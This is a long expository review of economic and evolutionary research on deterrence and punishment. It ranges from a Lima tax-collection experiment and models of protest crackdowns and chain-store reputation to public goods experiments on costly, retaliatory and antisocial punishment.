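In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2024), Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang tried the method on 13,432 people in the Lima district of Jesús María who had missed a property tax payment. The district could seize money from bank accounts only about 400 times a month. It normally notified everyone at once, sent legal writs to most of them, waited about three months, and then seized money mainly from those who owed the most, without announcing an order of enforcement.

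Kapon and colleagues randomly assigned the taxpayers to this procedure or to a new one. Under the new procedure, the district gave the 400 taxpayers with the highest priority a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which it would take the money. It told the next 400 that it would do so within twelve weeks and that they might move up at any time. It sent the rest only a notice of what they owed and a warning that they might move up. Whenever somebody paid, the district could use the freed capacity to threaten somebody else.

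Over five months, the district collected 9.2 per cent more tax under the new procedure, with almost the same number of seizures (533 compared with 531). Correcting for a few large payments reduces the gain to 7.5 per cent. The district also needed only about a third as many notices and writs.

These gains are useful but far from the complete change of behaviour possible in theory. One reason is that Jesús María already collected most of its taxes eventually, so there was no mass violation to undo. The threats also worked unevenly. An immediate deadline made people much more likely to pay, but second priority had only a small effect, and the lowest priority slightly reduced payment. This suggests taxpayers responded to threats aimed directly at them and reasoned little about the people above them on the list. The procedure can work without that reasoning, though more slowly, because it keeps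 moving people to the top.

A threat to a small group is more convincing, but if its members take weeks to pay, the punisher's capacity goes unused while it waits, a trade-off that the theory leaves out. Kapon and colleagues conclude that it may be better to threaten somewhat more people than the punisher could punish. Legal writs raised payments about as much as a top-priority warning, although the district enforced them only weakly. Many taxpayers evidently didn't know their real chance of punishment, which helped the district but could hurt a punisher whose targets underestimate that chance.

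The order in which offenders are punished can also depend on when they offend. In the mid-1990s, the Boston police invited gang members to a meeting and told them that they would concentrate on the next few gang killings. No gang then wanted to commit the first one. Chassang and colleagues cite evidence from dozens of cities that this programme, Operation Ceasefire, reduced homicides. But the programme also enlisted respected members of the community, so the reduction can't be attributed to the order of punishment alone.

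### Reacting before a crowd forms

In the lottery example, all 100 agents had offended before the punisher acted. A quicker punisher would face fewer offenders. Suppose twenty agents a day get a chance to offend, again with a gain of 1 and a harm of 4. A punisher that takes five days to respond may face 100 offenders at once, and needs 25 punishments to give each a one-in-four risk. If it responds within a day, it faces at most twenty offenders and needs five punishments. If it responds within five hours, it faces about four and needs one. Halving the response time deters as much as doubling the number of punishments.

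This calculation assumes that the punisher always uses the punishments it has. In *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions*, Jehiel and Leduc (2025) study when it would want to use them. In their model, activists get chances to join a movement at random times, and joining benefits them only if enough others join. A government or a rival lobby gets its own chances to punish a randomly chosen member. It wants to keep the movement small, and it slightly prefers punishing members to leaving them alone.

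If the punisher is slow, everybody joins. A fast punisher has trouble making its threat credible. If it has only one punishment left, using it on the first activist would leave it with nothing to deter everybody else. It would therefore rather keep the punishment in reserve, and the first activist knows this.

The reluctance disappears as the movement grows. Suppose belonging to a large movement is worth 1, punishment does a harm of 3.5, and the punisher has a single punishment and reacts immediately.

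- If three activists have joined, a fourth faces a one-in-four chance of punishment and an expected harm of 0.875. This is less than 1, so he joins, and so does everybody after him.
- If two have joined, a third knows that his joining would make the rest of the movement unstoppable. The punisher would then have no reason to save its punishment and would use it immediately. His expected harm is 3.5/3 = 1.17, so he stays out.
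- At most two activists therefore join. If a movement of two isn't worth joining, nobody joins at all.

One punishment can thus deter any number of activists if the punisher reacts quickly and the movement is worthwhile only with enough members. Speed doesn't help when everyone decides at once, as Jehiel and Leduc assume people do in a street demonstration. The punisher's capacity must then grow in proportion to the crowd, as in the lottery. If taking part brings a gain of 1 and being punished a harm of 4, the punisher must be able to punish more than 250 people to deter a crowd of 1,000.

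A harsher punishment can make deterrence worse in this model. If the harm is 8.5 instead of 3.5, a single punishment is enough to frighten newcomers until the movement has eight members, so the punisher can wait longer to use it, and as many as seven activists may join. Jehiel and Leduc compare this to a country that threatens a nuclear strike over a small offence, which goes ahead because nobody expects the country to use the weapon.

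Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, apply the same reasoning to a government that can crack down only once, by arresting a limited number of protesters at random. The government waits as long as the threat of arrest still frightens newcomers, so the protest can grow to just below the size at which the threat stops working. If the gain is 1 and the harm is 4, that size is about 40 when the government can arrest ten people and about 80 when it can arrest twenty. A government that can arrest more people may therefore face a larger protest. A government that can spread its arrests over several crackdowns has less reason to wait.

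If protesters can't see how many have joined, the government may wait even longer to avoid revealing the number. The protest can then grow past the point where arrests would deter anyone. Jehiel and Leduc infer that a government may gain by publishing the size of a protest through an independent source, though governments under pressure often do the opposite. They mention the hesitation of the Chinese leadership in 1989 and of the Egyptian government in 2011, but these examples don't test the argument. The result also depends on the assumption that a crackdown can't be repeated, which describes a democracy better than a dictatorship.

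A punisher that can identify who joined first, and can bind itself to punish that person, no longer needs to be faster than the crowd. It only has to punish soon enough for the first activist to care. Nobody then wants to go first, as with the Boston gangs. Without a binding commitment, nobody joining is just one of several possible outcomes, because the punisher loses nothing by punishing a later activist instead.

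People who don't fear punishment defeat this plan. The punisher has to punish each of them in turn, since sparing them would encourage others to pose as fearless. Ten fearless activists would exhaust a capacity of ten punishments, and everybody else could then join safely. If the punisher can recognise the fearless, it can let them join and keep a single punishment in reserve, which is enough to deter the rest. Jehiel and Leduc therefore conclude that such a punisher gains more from learning who is fearless than from a larger capacity.

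## Reputation and advertised punishment in evolving populations

Jehiel and Leduc's government had reason to save its only punishment, but a punisher that can punish as often as it likes may punish now, even when this leaves it worse off at the time, to deter the targets it will meet later.

### The chain store paradox

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that this motive is surprisingly hard to justify. He imagined a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, where a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1:

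| | Rival | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | a |
| Rival opens, chain shares | b | 0 |
| Rival opens, chain fights | b − 1 | −1 |

The rival gains b by opening and loses 1 if there is a price war. The chain never fights a rival that stays out, so the threat deters if the chance of a price war after opening is at least b. But a price war also costs the chain 1 and brings it nothing in that town.

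With 20 towns to protect, it seems sensible to fight the first rival as a warning to the other 19. Selten's argument against this starts from the end:

1. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to impress, so it shares the market. The rival knows this and opens.
2. In the town before, fighting can't change what will happen in the last town. The chain shares the market, and the rival opens.
3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first.

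All 20 rivals therefore open, and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he didn't expect well-informed people to behave this way.

The argument assumes that the rivals are certain of the chain's payoffs. In Kreps and Wilson's model, they instead believe there is a small probability that the chain is "strong", meaning it would rather fight than share. A weak chain has the payoffs in the table, but it may fight so that later rivals mistake it for a strong one. The rivals see everything that happened in earlier towns, and if the chain ever shares a market, they conclude that it is weak and are never deterred by it again.

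Let d be the rivals' belief that the chain is strong, and n the number of towns left. In equilibrium, a rival stays out if d is greater than b to the power n. If b is 1/2 and d is 1/10, this is true as long as at least four towns are left, since 1/16 is below 1/10 and 1/8 is above it. Kreps and Wilson's formulas give these chances of a price war if a rival opens:

| Towns left | Weak chain fights | Overall chance of a fight | Rival's choice |
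|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 | 1 | stay out |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | stay out |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | open |

The first 17 of the 20 rivals therefore stay out without the chain having to fight any of them. If it fights the eighteenth, the belief that it is strong rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The number of towns at the end where rivals are willing to open depends on how likely they initially think it is that the chain is strong, not on the total number of towns. If they thought there was only one chance in a thousand, they would be willing to open in the last nine towns instead of the last three, even if the chain had hundreds of branches.

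Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar conclusion in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, published in the same journal issue. They argued that a costly price war against an early rival can be rational if it deters others. They were replying to economists who had often argued that selling at a loss to drive out rivals is irrational, because a firm can protect its monopoly in cheaper or more certain ways.

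A target can also build a reputation. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the chain faces a single rival that has many chances to enter, and each is unsure of the other's payoffs. This uncertainty makes the rival's counter-threat credible, just as it does the chain's threat. Both may then keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, although it is almost certain from the start that both will lose money in the short run.

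### Copying instead of reasoning

Few people reason backwards through 20 rounds, and no animal does. Evolutionary game theory replaces this reasoning with imitation. Agents in a large population each follow a strategy, meet at random, and copy strategies that earn more. In the most common version, the replicator equation, the share of agents using a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. A population is evolutionarily stable if a few agents who switch to another strategy earn less and so disappear. Punishers in these models don't need to foresee the benefits of a reputation, but punishing spreads only if it has an above-average payoff.

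### How a fuller record can destroy deterrence

In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals learn the chain's history without spending money or time. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, ask what happens if targets have to spend something to learn this history, even if only the time it takes to listen to gossip.

In their game, a defender owns something worth v, and a challenger can take it or respect her property. If he takes it, she can yield, which gives him v and leaves her with 0, or fight, in which case each loses c on average. Once he has taken it, she would do better to yield, so her threat to fight has the credibility problem Schelling described. Before he decides, the challenger can give up an amount a to learn her reputation. There are three sensible kinds of challenger: takers, who always take; respecters, who never do; and checkers,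 who learn the defender's reputation and take only if she is known for yielding.

Suppose that a share f of defenders always fight and the rest always yield. The challengers' average payoffs are:

- takers: (1 − f) × v − f × c
- respecters: 0
- checkers: (1 − f) × v − a

Berger and De Silva's simulations use v = 1, c = 1.5 and a = 0.1. With these values, checking is better than always taking if f is above 0.07, and better than always respecting if f is below 0.9. It is better than both only when defenders differ enough for the information to be useful.

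Even a small loss of payoff from gathering information undermines deterrence. If every defender fights, checkers take that loss to learn what they could have assumed, so respecters do better and replace them. Once everybody respects property, no defender has to fight, and yielders do as well as fighters. The number of yielders can then drift upwards by chance. When f falls below v / (v + c), which is 0.4 here, takers do better than respecters and deterrence can collapse. The opposite state, in which all challengers take and all defenders yield, is evolutionarily stable. A lone fighter would only get into fights that lower its payoff, and a lone respecter would give up what everybody else is taking.

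Deterrence can nevertheless last if checkers learn only what a defender did the last time somebody took from her. As yielders accumulate, f drops below 0.9 long before it reaches 0.4, so checkers return before takers do. Checkers leave fighters alone but take v from yielders. Takers take property from both, and fighters also lose c. Fighters therefore do better than yielders if the share of checkers times v exceeds the share of takers times c. Their number recovers, checking stops being worthwhile, and the checkers disappear again. The set of all mixtures in which challengers respect property and most defenders would fight is stable, although no single mixture of strategies is. If the loss from checking is small compared with the loss from fighting, only populations that start close to universal taking and yielding fail to reach this set.

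When checkers can see a longer record of past encounters, defenders settle at fighting only about 40 per cent of the time. A checker uses the record to estimate how often a defender fights, and he respects her if the estimate is above 40 per cent, because taking from her then has a negative expected value. A defender who fights just often enough to pass this test is as safe from checkers as one who always fights, and she gets into fewer fights with takers.

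The information is then worthless, because a challenger who takes from such a defender gets 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0 on average, the same as he would get by respecting her. Under the short record, by contrast, a checker who identified a fighter avoided a certain loss of 1.5. Suppose that yielders start to increase again and make up a share y of defenders, while the rest fight 40 per cent of the time. Takers earn y × v on average and checkers earn y × v − a. Checkers earn less than takers however many yielders there are, so the process that restored deterrence under the short record no longer works.

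Berger and De Silva tested this in simulations of 10,000 agents, who made occasional mistakes and copied the strategy that had brought their friends the most wealth. When checkers could see only a defender's last response, about 70 per cent of challengers in a typical run came to respect property unconditionally and about 20 per cent were checkers. When they could see the last 35 responses, defenders first clustered near 40 per cent, respecters then replaced the checkers, yielders came back, and takers finally became dominant. As the record grew longer, defenders' average payoff fell gradually until deterrence suddenly broke down.

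Deterrence also failed in the simulations when fights caused only small losses. Both sides lose the same amount, c, in a fight, so this result doesn't show whether the challenger's small loss or the defender's explains the failure. The challenger's loss is the more likely explanation, because a low c makes taking more attractive and reduces the loss a checker can avoid.

### Punishers who advertise

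A punisher could also give up some of its payoff to publicise its punishments. Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, study this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each pair of agents plays once. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. A punisher cooperates, but if its partner defects, it gives up c to reduce the partner's payoff by h.

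An advertising punisher also pays θ to let its future partners know what it did. This creates an opportunity for a new kind of defector. A fearful defector cooperates with punishers who have advertised and defects against everybody else, while a plain defector ignores the advertisements. Let x be the share of advertising punishers and y the share of plain defectors, with fearful defectors making up the rest. In a very large population, the average payoffs are:

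- advertising punisher: (1 − y) − y × (1 + c + θ)
- plain defector: x × (2 − h)
- fearful defector: x

The conditions for success follow from these payoffs:

- Fear pays better than defiance if h is more than 1, which is what a defector gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating. The costs c and θ make no difference to this comparison.
- Once the plain defectors have gone, punishers get 1 from every encounter and fearful defectors get only x, because they still defect against each other. Punishers therefore spread, whatever their costs.
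- When punishers are rare, they can spread only if plain defectors make up less than 1 / (2 + c + θ) of the population. With c and θ both equal to 1, the limit is a quarter.

Advertising helps punishers only through the agents who respond to it, so it is wasted if there are no fearful defectors. Punishers then do better than plain defectors only if their share of the population exceeds (1 + c + θ) / (h + c + θ). With c = 1 and h = 3, this threshold is 1/2 without advertising and 3/5 when θ is 1. The increase is a disadvantage for punishers who advertise, because under Cimpeanu and Han's payoffs punishers die out below the threshold and take over above it. Cimpeanu and Han, however, interpret the increase as a slight advantage.

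Advertising also helps punishers against second-order free-riders, which cooperate but leave punishing to others. Without advertising, free-riders get higher payoffs than punishers whenever anybody defects, since they suffer the same exploitation but lose nothing by punishing. Fearful defectors reverse this by cooperating with known punishers and continuing to exploit free-riders. A punisher gets 1 from a fearful defector that has heard it punishes, while a free-rider gets −1, so punishing benefits the punisher as well as others.

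The formulas leave out the first time a fearful defector meets a punisher that hasn't yet advertised. Cimpeanu and Han include these encounters in simulations of 100 agents, who all play each other in every round and gradually copy more successful agents. They ran each combination of parameter values 500 times. Without advertising, cooperation was common only if punishment harmed the target more than three times as much as it harmed the punisher. When advertising reduced a punisher's payoff very little (θ = 0.01), almost half of the agents cooperated even if punishment harmed the punisher more than the target, and about 70 per cent did so if it harmed the target more than one and a half times as much as it harmed the punisher.

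The difference in welfare was larger. An agent that cooperated with all 99 others, and met only cooperation, would get 99 per round. When punishment was highly efficient, average payoffs in most cases were around −25 without advertising and around 75 with it. A single advertised punishment could make all the fearful defectors cooperate, whereas ordinary punishers had to punish repeatedly. Advertising didn't always help. If each punishment cost more than 2, average payoffs fell sharply, and expensive advertising added nothing to cooperation when punishment was already very efficient.

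Cimpeanu and Han present this as an explanation that doesn't rely on reputation, which is hard to accept because a fearful defector has to know which of its partners has advertised. In their model, only agents that have punished someone can advertise. If others could send the same signal without punishing, fearful defectors would have less reason to believe it, as with the unverifiable claims in Welburn and colleagues' model.

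### Why the two results on information differ

Berger and De Silva find that too much information destroys deterrence, while Cimpeanu and Han find that publicising punishment promotes cooperation. The models differ in which players give up payoff for the information and in what it reveals.

| | Kreps and Wilson | Berger and De Silva | Cimpeanu and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for information | nobody | the target | the punisher |
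| What the target learns | every past response | the last response or many | that the punisher has punished |
| Can a punisher punish only sometimes? | yes, but one lapse exposes it | yes | no |

If targets must give up some payoff to get information about punishers, they stop using it as soon as punishers become alike. Deterrence then depends on targets using it again when punishers start to differ. A fearful defector gives up no payoff to read advertisements, so it has no reason to stop reading them when almost everybody is a punisher.

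The second difference explains why a fuller record does harm in only one model. Cimpeanu and Han's punishers always punish defectors, so an advertisement reliably predicts what they will do next. Berger and De Silva's defenders can choose how often to fight, and a long record lets them fight only as often as they must to stay protected. Kreps and Wilson's rivals also see a full record, but a weak chain still can't fight only some of the time, because a strong chain never backs down, so backing down once reveals that a chain is weak.

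The findings are therefore compatible. Cimpeanu and Han's advertisement resembles Berger and De Silva's short record, since both reveal a recent punishment but not how often the punisher lets offenders go. Advertising might well be less effective if punishers could publicise one harsh act and then punish less afterwards, but Cimpeanu and Han's model doesn't include such punishers.

### Punishers who watch from outside

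In both evolutionary models the victim does the punishing. *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) instead has a separate population of overseers, each of whom watches one player in a public goods game, where each player either keeps a sum or puts it in a shared pot that is multiplied and split equally. If five players share a pot that triples, a player who puts in 1 gets back only 3/5 of it, so keeping the money gains 0.4. A fine of 1 for keeping the money makes contributing the better choice if more than 40 per cent of overseers punish, which is the deterrence condition with q at zero.

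The overseers' own incentives depend on how the players behave. Let u be how much better off a punishing overseer is than a non-punishing one when the player contributes, and w the same difference when the player doesn't, after subtracting the cost of punishing. If a share k of players contribute, punishing spreads among overseers when:

k × u + (1 − k) × w > 0

The signs of u and w decide what happens in the long run:

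| u (player contributes) | w (player keeps the money) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | all players contribute and all overseers punish |
| zero | positive | all players contribute and enough overseers punish |
| positive | negative | either full contribution and punishment, or neither |
| negative | positive | contribution and punishment rise and fall in endless cycles |
| negative | negative | contribution and punishment both die out |

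In the case with two possible outcomes, being ready to punish is an advantage if most people behave well, but confronting actual offenders leaves the punisher worse off. With u = 0.2 and w = −0.2, punishing spreads if more than half of the players contribute and declines if fewer do. The final outcome also depends on how many overseers punish at the start. The tipping point here comes from the overseers' incentives, unlike the one in the lottery with a fixed number of punishments, which came from the punisher's limited capacity.

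The cycles occur when the signs are reversed. Punishing is then an advantage as long as there are offenders, so punishers multiply and players begin to contribute. Once most players contribute, being a punisher is a disadvantage, and punishers become rarer until the threat is too weak to deter. Offenders then return, and the number of punishers rises again. The number of contributors lags slightly behind the number of punishers, and the size of the swings in both depends on their starting numbers.

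Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback from the players' behaviour can by itself explain why costly punishment evolves. But full cooperation from every starting point requires w to be positive, which means that punishing an offender gives a higher net payoff than ignoring him. The model assumes this advantage without explaining its source. It is more convincing as a warning to designers of such systems that the same fine can produce lasting order, collapse or permanent instability, depending on what punishers gain when there is nobody to punish. The model also leaves out antisocial punishment, in which agents punish cooperators.

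### Agents who spare offenders and penalise enforcers

Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, studies people who leave punishment to others, as second-order free-riders do, but also make it harder on those who do punish. In his example, a leader packs a court with loyalists, defenders of the institution protest, and part of the public excuses the leader and blames the protesters for the conflict.

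The model has three strategies: defending institutions, disrupting them, and sparing disruptors while penalising the people who confront them. Topaz calls those who use the third strategy the non-punishing public. He assumes that defenders drive out disruptors when only those two are present, which is the most favourable assumption for deterrence. The public drives out defenders because it avoids the burden of vigilance. In the first version of the model, disruptors then drive out the public because it doesn't punish them, so the three strategies form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

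Whether the population keeps cycling among the three strategies depends on how fast each one grows or shrinks when it is rare. When almost everybody uses one strategy, one of the other two grows and the third shrinks. If the product of the three rates of shrinking exceeds the product of the three rates of growth, the swings become ever more extreme. Disruptors almost vanish and then take over again, and each period of dominance lasts longer than the one before. If the product of the growth rates is larger, the population settles into a mixture that always includes some disruptors.

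In the second version, the public can also spread among disruptors, perhaps because it gets favours or security in return for its tolerance, and the two can then coexist. Let B be the rate at which rare defenders grow among disruptors, and V the rate at which they shrink among the public. Let E be the rate at which rare disruptors grow among the public. Defenders disappear if the public's own growth rate among disruptors is at least:

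B / (1 + V / E)

If V and E are equal, this threshold is B / 2. Defenders can therefore die out even though they are twice as good as the public at displacing disruptors. Below the threshold, all three strategies survive, but defenders are only a small minority near it.

These results treat the population as infinitely large, so a strategy can always recover from a tiny share. In a finite population, a strategy is gone once its last user switches. Topaz simulated the first version with one set of growth rates for which the swings should become more extreme. In populations of 1,000, the non-punishing public was the first strategy to disappear in 74 per cent of runs. Defenders then usually beat the disruptors, and all agents ended up as defenders in 73 per cent of runs, compared with 89 per cent in populations of 100,000. When agents occasionally picked a strategy at random, lost strategies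 could return, and disruptors kept coming back. In populations of at least 1,000, disruptors were in the majority between 19 and 45 per cent of the time.

The evidence for the public's strategy is indirect. Topaz cites survey experiments in which candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percentage points of the vote overall, but only about 3.5 points in the scenarios most like real elections. Other studies found that uncivil debate lowers political trust and that extreme or violent protest loses support. As he acknowledges, nobody has tested whether people who excuse violations also penalise those who object to them. The model's results also depend on defenders being at a disadvantage among the public even when there are no disruptors to confront.

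## Punishment and retaliation in experiments with people

In most of the evolutionary models, punishers must accept a loss. Economists have tested whether people will punish at a loss when the money is real and the other players are strangers, usually by having them play a public goods game with punishment. Researchers have since tried the game on language models.

### A game in which punishing doesn't pay

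Four players each receive 20 tokens, which they exchange for money at the end. Each player keeps some tokens and puts the rest in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put in nothing. If a player contributes x and the whole group contributes X, that player earns:

20 − x + 0.4 × X

A token in the pot is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so that player loses 0.6 on each token. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32, and if nobody contributes, each earns 20. A free-rider among three full contributors earns 44, while the contributors earn 24 each.

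The players then see what everyone contributed and can spend tokens to reduce one another's earnings. In the usual version, each token spent removes three from the target. A free-rider gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20, so the other three players can cancel the gain by spending a total of four tokens.

In a single-round game, a value-maximiser who cares only about money won't spend tokens on punishment, because the contributions are already in the pot and punishing brings nothing back. Even a player who wants the free-rider to suffer would rather have the other two pay for it. Since everybody can foresee this, the threat of punishment isn't credible and nobody contributes. Repeating the game for a fixed, announced number of rounds makes no difference, because Selten's chain-store argument applies here too.

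Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people behave quite differently. Their article, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000, used another scale of punishment. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings, and the cost to the punisher rose from one token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. If three full contributors each assigned one point to a free-rider, his earnings would fall from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 he could have earned by contributing.

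Participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group, while others joined a new group every round and had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed the other players' contributions in random order, so nobody could build a reputation. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of participants contributed nothing in the final round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the tokens. The fixed groups contributed the most, and 82.5 per cent of their members contributed everything in the final round.

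Participants also punished a player more heavily the further that player's contribution fell below the group's standard. Even a reluctant free-rider therefore had a reason to contribute a little more, since doing so would reduce the punishment.

*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) reports an experiment with 240 students in which each unit of money spent on punishment took three from the target. No two students met more than once, so punishers could not benefit if a target behaved better later. Even so, about 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once in six rounds.

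### What the threat does and what the punishment does

Contributions in these experiments rise as soon as punishment becomes possible, before anybody has used it. Comparing two simpler games also isolates the effect of the threat. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the most common offer is nothing in the dictator game and half the money in the ultimatum game.

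The evidence that a punished person behaves better afterwards is much weaker. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, conclude from earlier experiments that punishment doesn't consistently stop its targets from cheating again. They suggest that the target's guess about the punisher's motive may explain the mixed results. A target who sees a fine as a response to his cheating learns that p, the chance of punishment after acting, is higher than he thought. But if he thinks the punisher was trying to get ahead of him, he has no reason to expect better treatment for cooperating, and he may retaliate.

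Their own experiment shows how hard that guess is. They recruited 2,010 people from representative samples in Britain and the United States and had each play six games once. In the basic game, the participant has 70 pence and another player has 30. The other player can steal 20 pence or do nothing, and the participant can then pay 10 pence to destroy 30 pence of the other's money. Each of the other five games changes one feature: a computer decides whether to steal, the punishment destroys only 10 pence, the victim is a third person, the thief starts out much poorer than the victim, or the thief starts out nearly as rich.

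Each possible motive predicts a different pattern across the twelve decisions. People who punish to protect themselves from future theft should punish every thief who chose to rob them, but not a thief when the computer chose the theft. People who only dislike being poorer than someone else should punish a thief only if the thief ends up richer than they are. The percentages below combine the counts for the two countries.

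| Pattern of punishment | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| never punishes | 43.4% |
| punishes thieves when this makes everybody's money more equal | 6.8% |
| punishes only a thief who ends up richer than the participant | 6.4% |
| punishes every deliberate thief, whoever the victim is | 1.2% |
| punishes deliberate thieves who robbed the participant | 0.7% |
| punishes whenever the participant lost money, even by the computer's choice | 0.5% |
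| fits no pattern exactly | 40.6% |

Fewer than 2 per cent of participants therefore punished exactly as someone who wanted to change behaviour would. This figure understates how common that motive was, because a single slip in twelve decisions puts a participant in the last row, and nobody could change a thief's later behaviour in games that each pair played only once. When Claessens and colleagues allowed for slips, norm enforcement became more common, though still less common than seeking equality. In addition, 38 per cent of participants didn't believe that their choices affected anybody else's money.

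If the result holds up, the threat of punishment depends on the target's wealth as well as on the act. A punisher who dislikes being poorer than others gives a rich player a good reason not to steal, but gives a poor player none, since the poor player can steal and still have less than the punisher. Such a punisher's threat is credible, however, because destroying the thief's money is what the punisher wants at that moment, whether or not it affects later thefts.

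### Threats that make their sender angrier

Anger can make a threat credible in the same way. Fehr and Gächter recall the American petrol queues of 1979, where drivers fought people who pushed in, even though they were unlikely to meet them again. One motorist was shot dead. Free-riding also angered contributors in the public goods experiments, and the less the free-rider gave, the angrier they were.

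In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) turn this into a model in which a player can change what he later wants to do just by sending a message. Player 1 can share, which gives her $7 and player 2 $13, or grab. If she grabs, player 2 can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If player 2 cares only about money, he will accept, so she grabs.

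Now suppose that he can be frustrated. His frustration is the difference between the payoff he expected and the best he can still get, if that difference is positive. His utility is:

his money − θ × his frustration × her money

Here θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt her. If he expected her to share, he expected $13 and can now get only $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated and accepts the $3 whatever θ is.

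With a large enough θ, the game has two equilibria. In one, he expects her to share and would punish a grab, so she shares. In the other, he expects a grab and accepts it. A threat can move the players from the second to the first. If he threatens to punish and thinks she believes him, he expects her to share, and a grab would then disappoint him enough that he would carry out the threat. His raised expectations are enough to bind him, whereas Schelling's punishers had to burn a bridge or hire an agent.

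Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model with 294 participants, who played 20 rounds with changing partners and amounts of money. In half of the sessions, player 2 could send player 1 a message, and 54 per cent of the messages contained a threat. The next table gives the results. The comparison between threats and other messages covers only the games in which player 1 made only one decision.

| | Player 1 shared | Player 2 punished a grab |
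|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | 41% | 30% |
| Messages possible | 58% | 30% |
| after a threat | 66% | 43% |
| after another message | 46% | 18% |

The experimenters decided which sessions allowed messages, so the rise in sharing from 41 to 58 per cent is good evidence that communication deters. The comparison between threats and other messages is weaker evidence, because player 2 chose what to write, and people who were going to punish anyway may have been more likely to say so.

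In the games with a single decision for player 1, messages raised her average estimate of the chance of punishment from 41 to 60 per cent, while player 2's own stated chance of punishing rose only from 38 to 45 per cent. Grabbing gained her $10 but risked the whole of her larger share, so in the version above only a chance of punishment of at least 10/17, or 59 per cent, would deter her. Her estimate just reached that level, although player 2's stated chance of punishing stayed below it. Anger made the threats somewhat more credible, but much of the deterrence came from player 1 overestimating that anger.

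Player 2 also punished less often when it cost him more. Without messages, he punished 65 per cent of grabs when he had to give up $1 to do so, and 8 per cent when he had to give up $5. People will give up only so much money to act on anger, and a target who knows this can grab with little risk by leaving the other player enough to lose.

### When the target strikes back

The early public goods experiments protected punishers from retaliation. Players knew how much punishment they had received but not who had inflicted it, and the round ended after the punishment stage. Nikos Nikiforakis removed this protection in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008) by adding a third stage, in which targets could spend tokens to punish those who had punished them.

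About a quarter of all punishments drew retaliation. Contributors became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups without any punishment. If a player who spends one token on punishment has a one-in-four chance of losing three tokens in return, the expected cost of punishing rises from 1 token to 1.75, even though the free-rider harms only those who punish him. This is the same counter-threat as in the river dispute, except that people carried it out.

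Retaliation costs money and returns none, so a value-maximiser who cares only about money would not retaliate either. Anger evidently makes the free-rider's threat to retaliate credible, just as it does the contributor's threat to punish. Outside the laboratory, people who are punished can usually retaliate, so the high contributions in the version that protects punishers from retaliation probably overstate what peer punishment can achieve there.

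Even without retaliation, punishment is an expensive way to produce cooperation. When a token spent on punishment takes three from the target, the group loses four tokens. An extra token in the pot adds only 0.6 to the group's earnings, so each token spent on punishment must bring in about 6.7 extra tokens of contributions for the group to break even. A group can recover the loss over many rounds if the threat alone keeps people contributing, but not if it has to keep punishing.

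In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber and colleagues had 104 students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. A player could cooperate, defect, or pay 1 to make the partner lose 4. The option to punish increased cooperation but left average earnings unchanged. The players who earned the most punished the least, and they tended to respond to defection by defecting instead.

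This correlation doesn't prove that punishing made people poorer, because someone who happens to meet many defectors will earn little and have more reasons to be angry. But a player can also put pressure on a defector by no longer cooperating, which costs nothing extra and is less likely to start a feud. This works in pairs, but in a group of four, a contributor who withdraws also hurts the other two contributors. That is one reason public goods games need a punishment that can target one player.

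### Punishing the generous

Some people punish those who contribute more than they do. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the standard game with sixteen comparable groups of participants around the world and found that this antisocial punishment varied widely, from places where people punished only low contributors to places where they punished high contributors just as much. It was sometimes strong enough to cancel the whole benefit of allowing punishment.

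*Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* contrasts students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, who soon learned to profit from cooperation, with students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many of whom paid to punish generous participants. Each sample consisted of students from a single city, so the results are weak evidence about whole nations. Across the sixteen groups, antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law, but a comparison of so few places can't establish which causes which.

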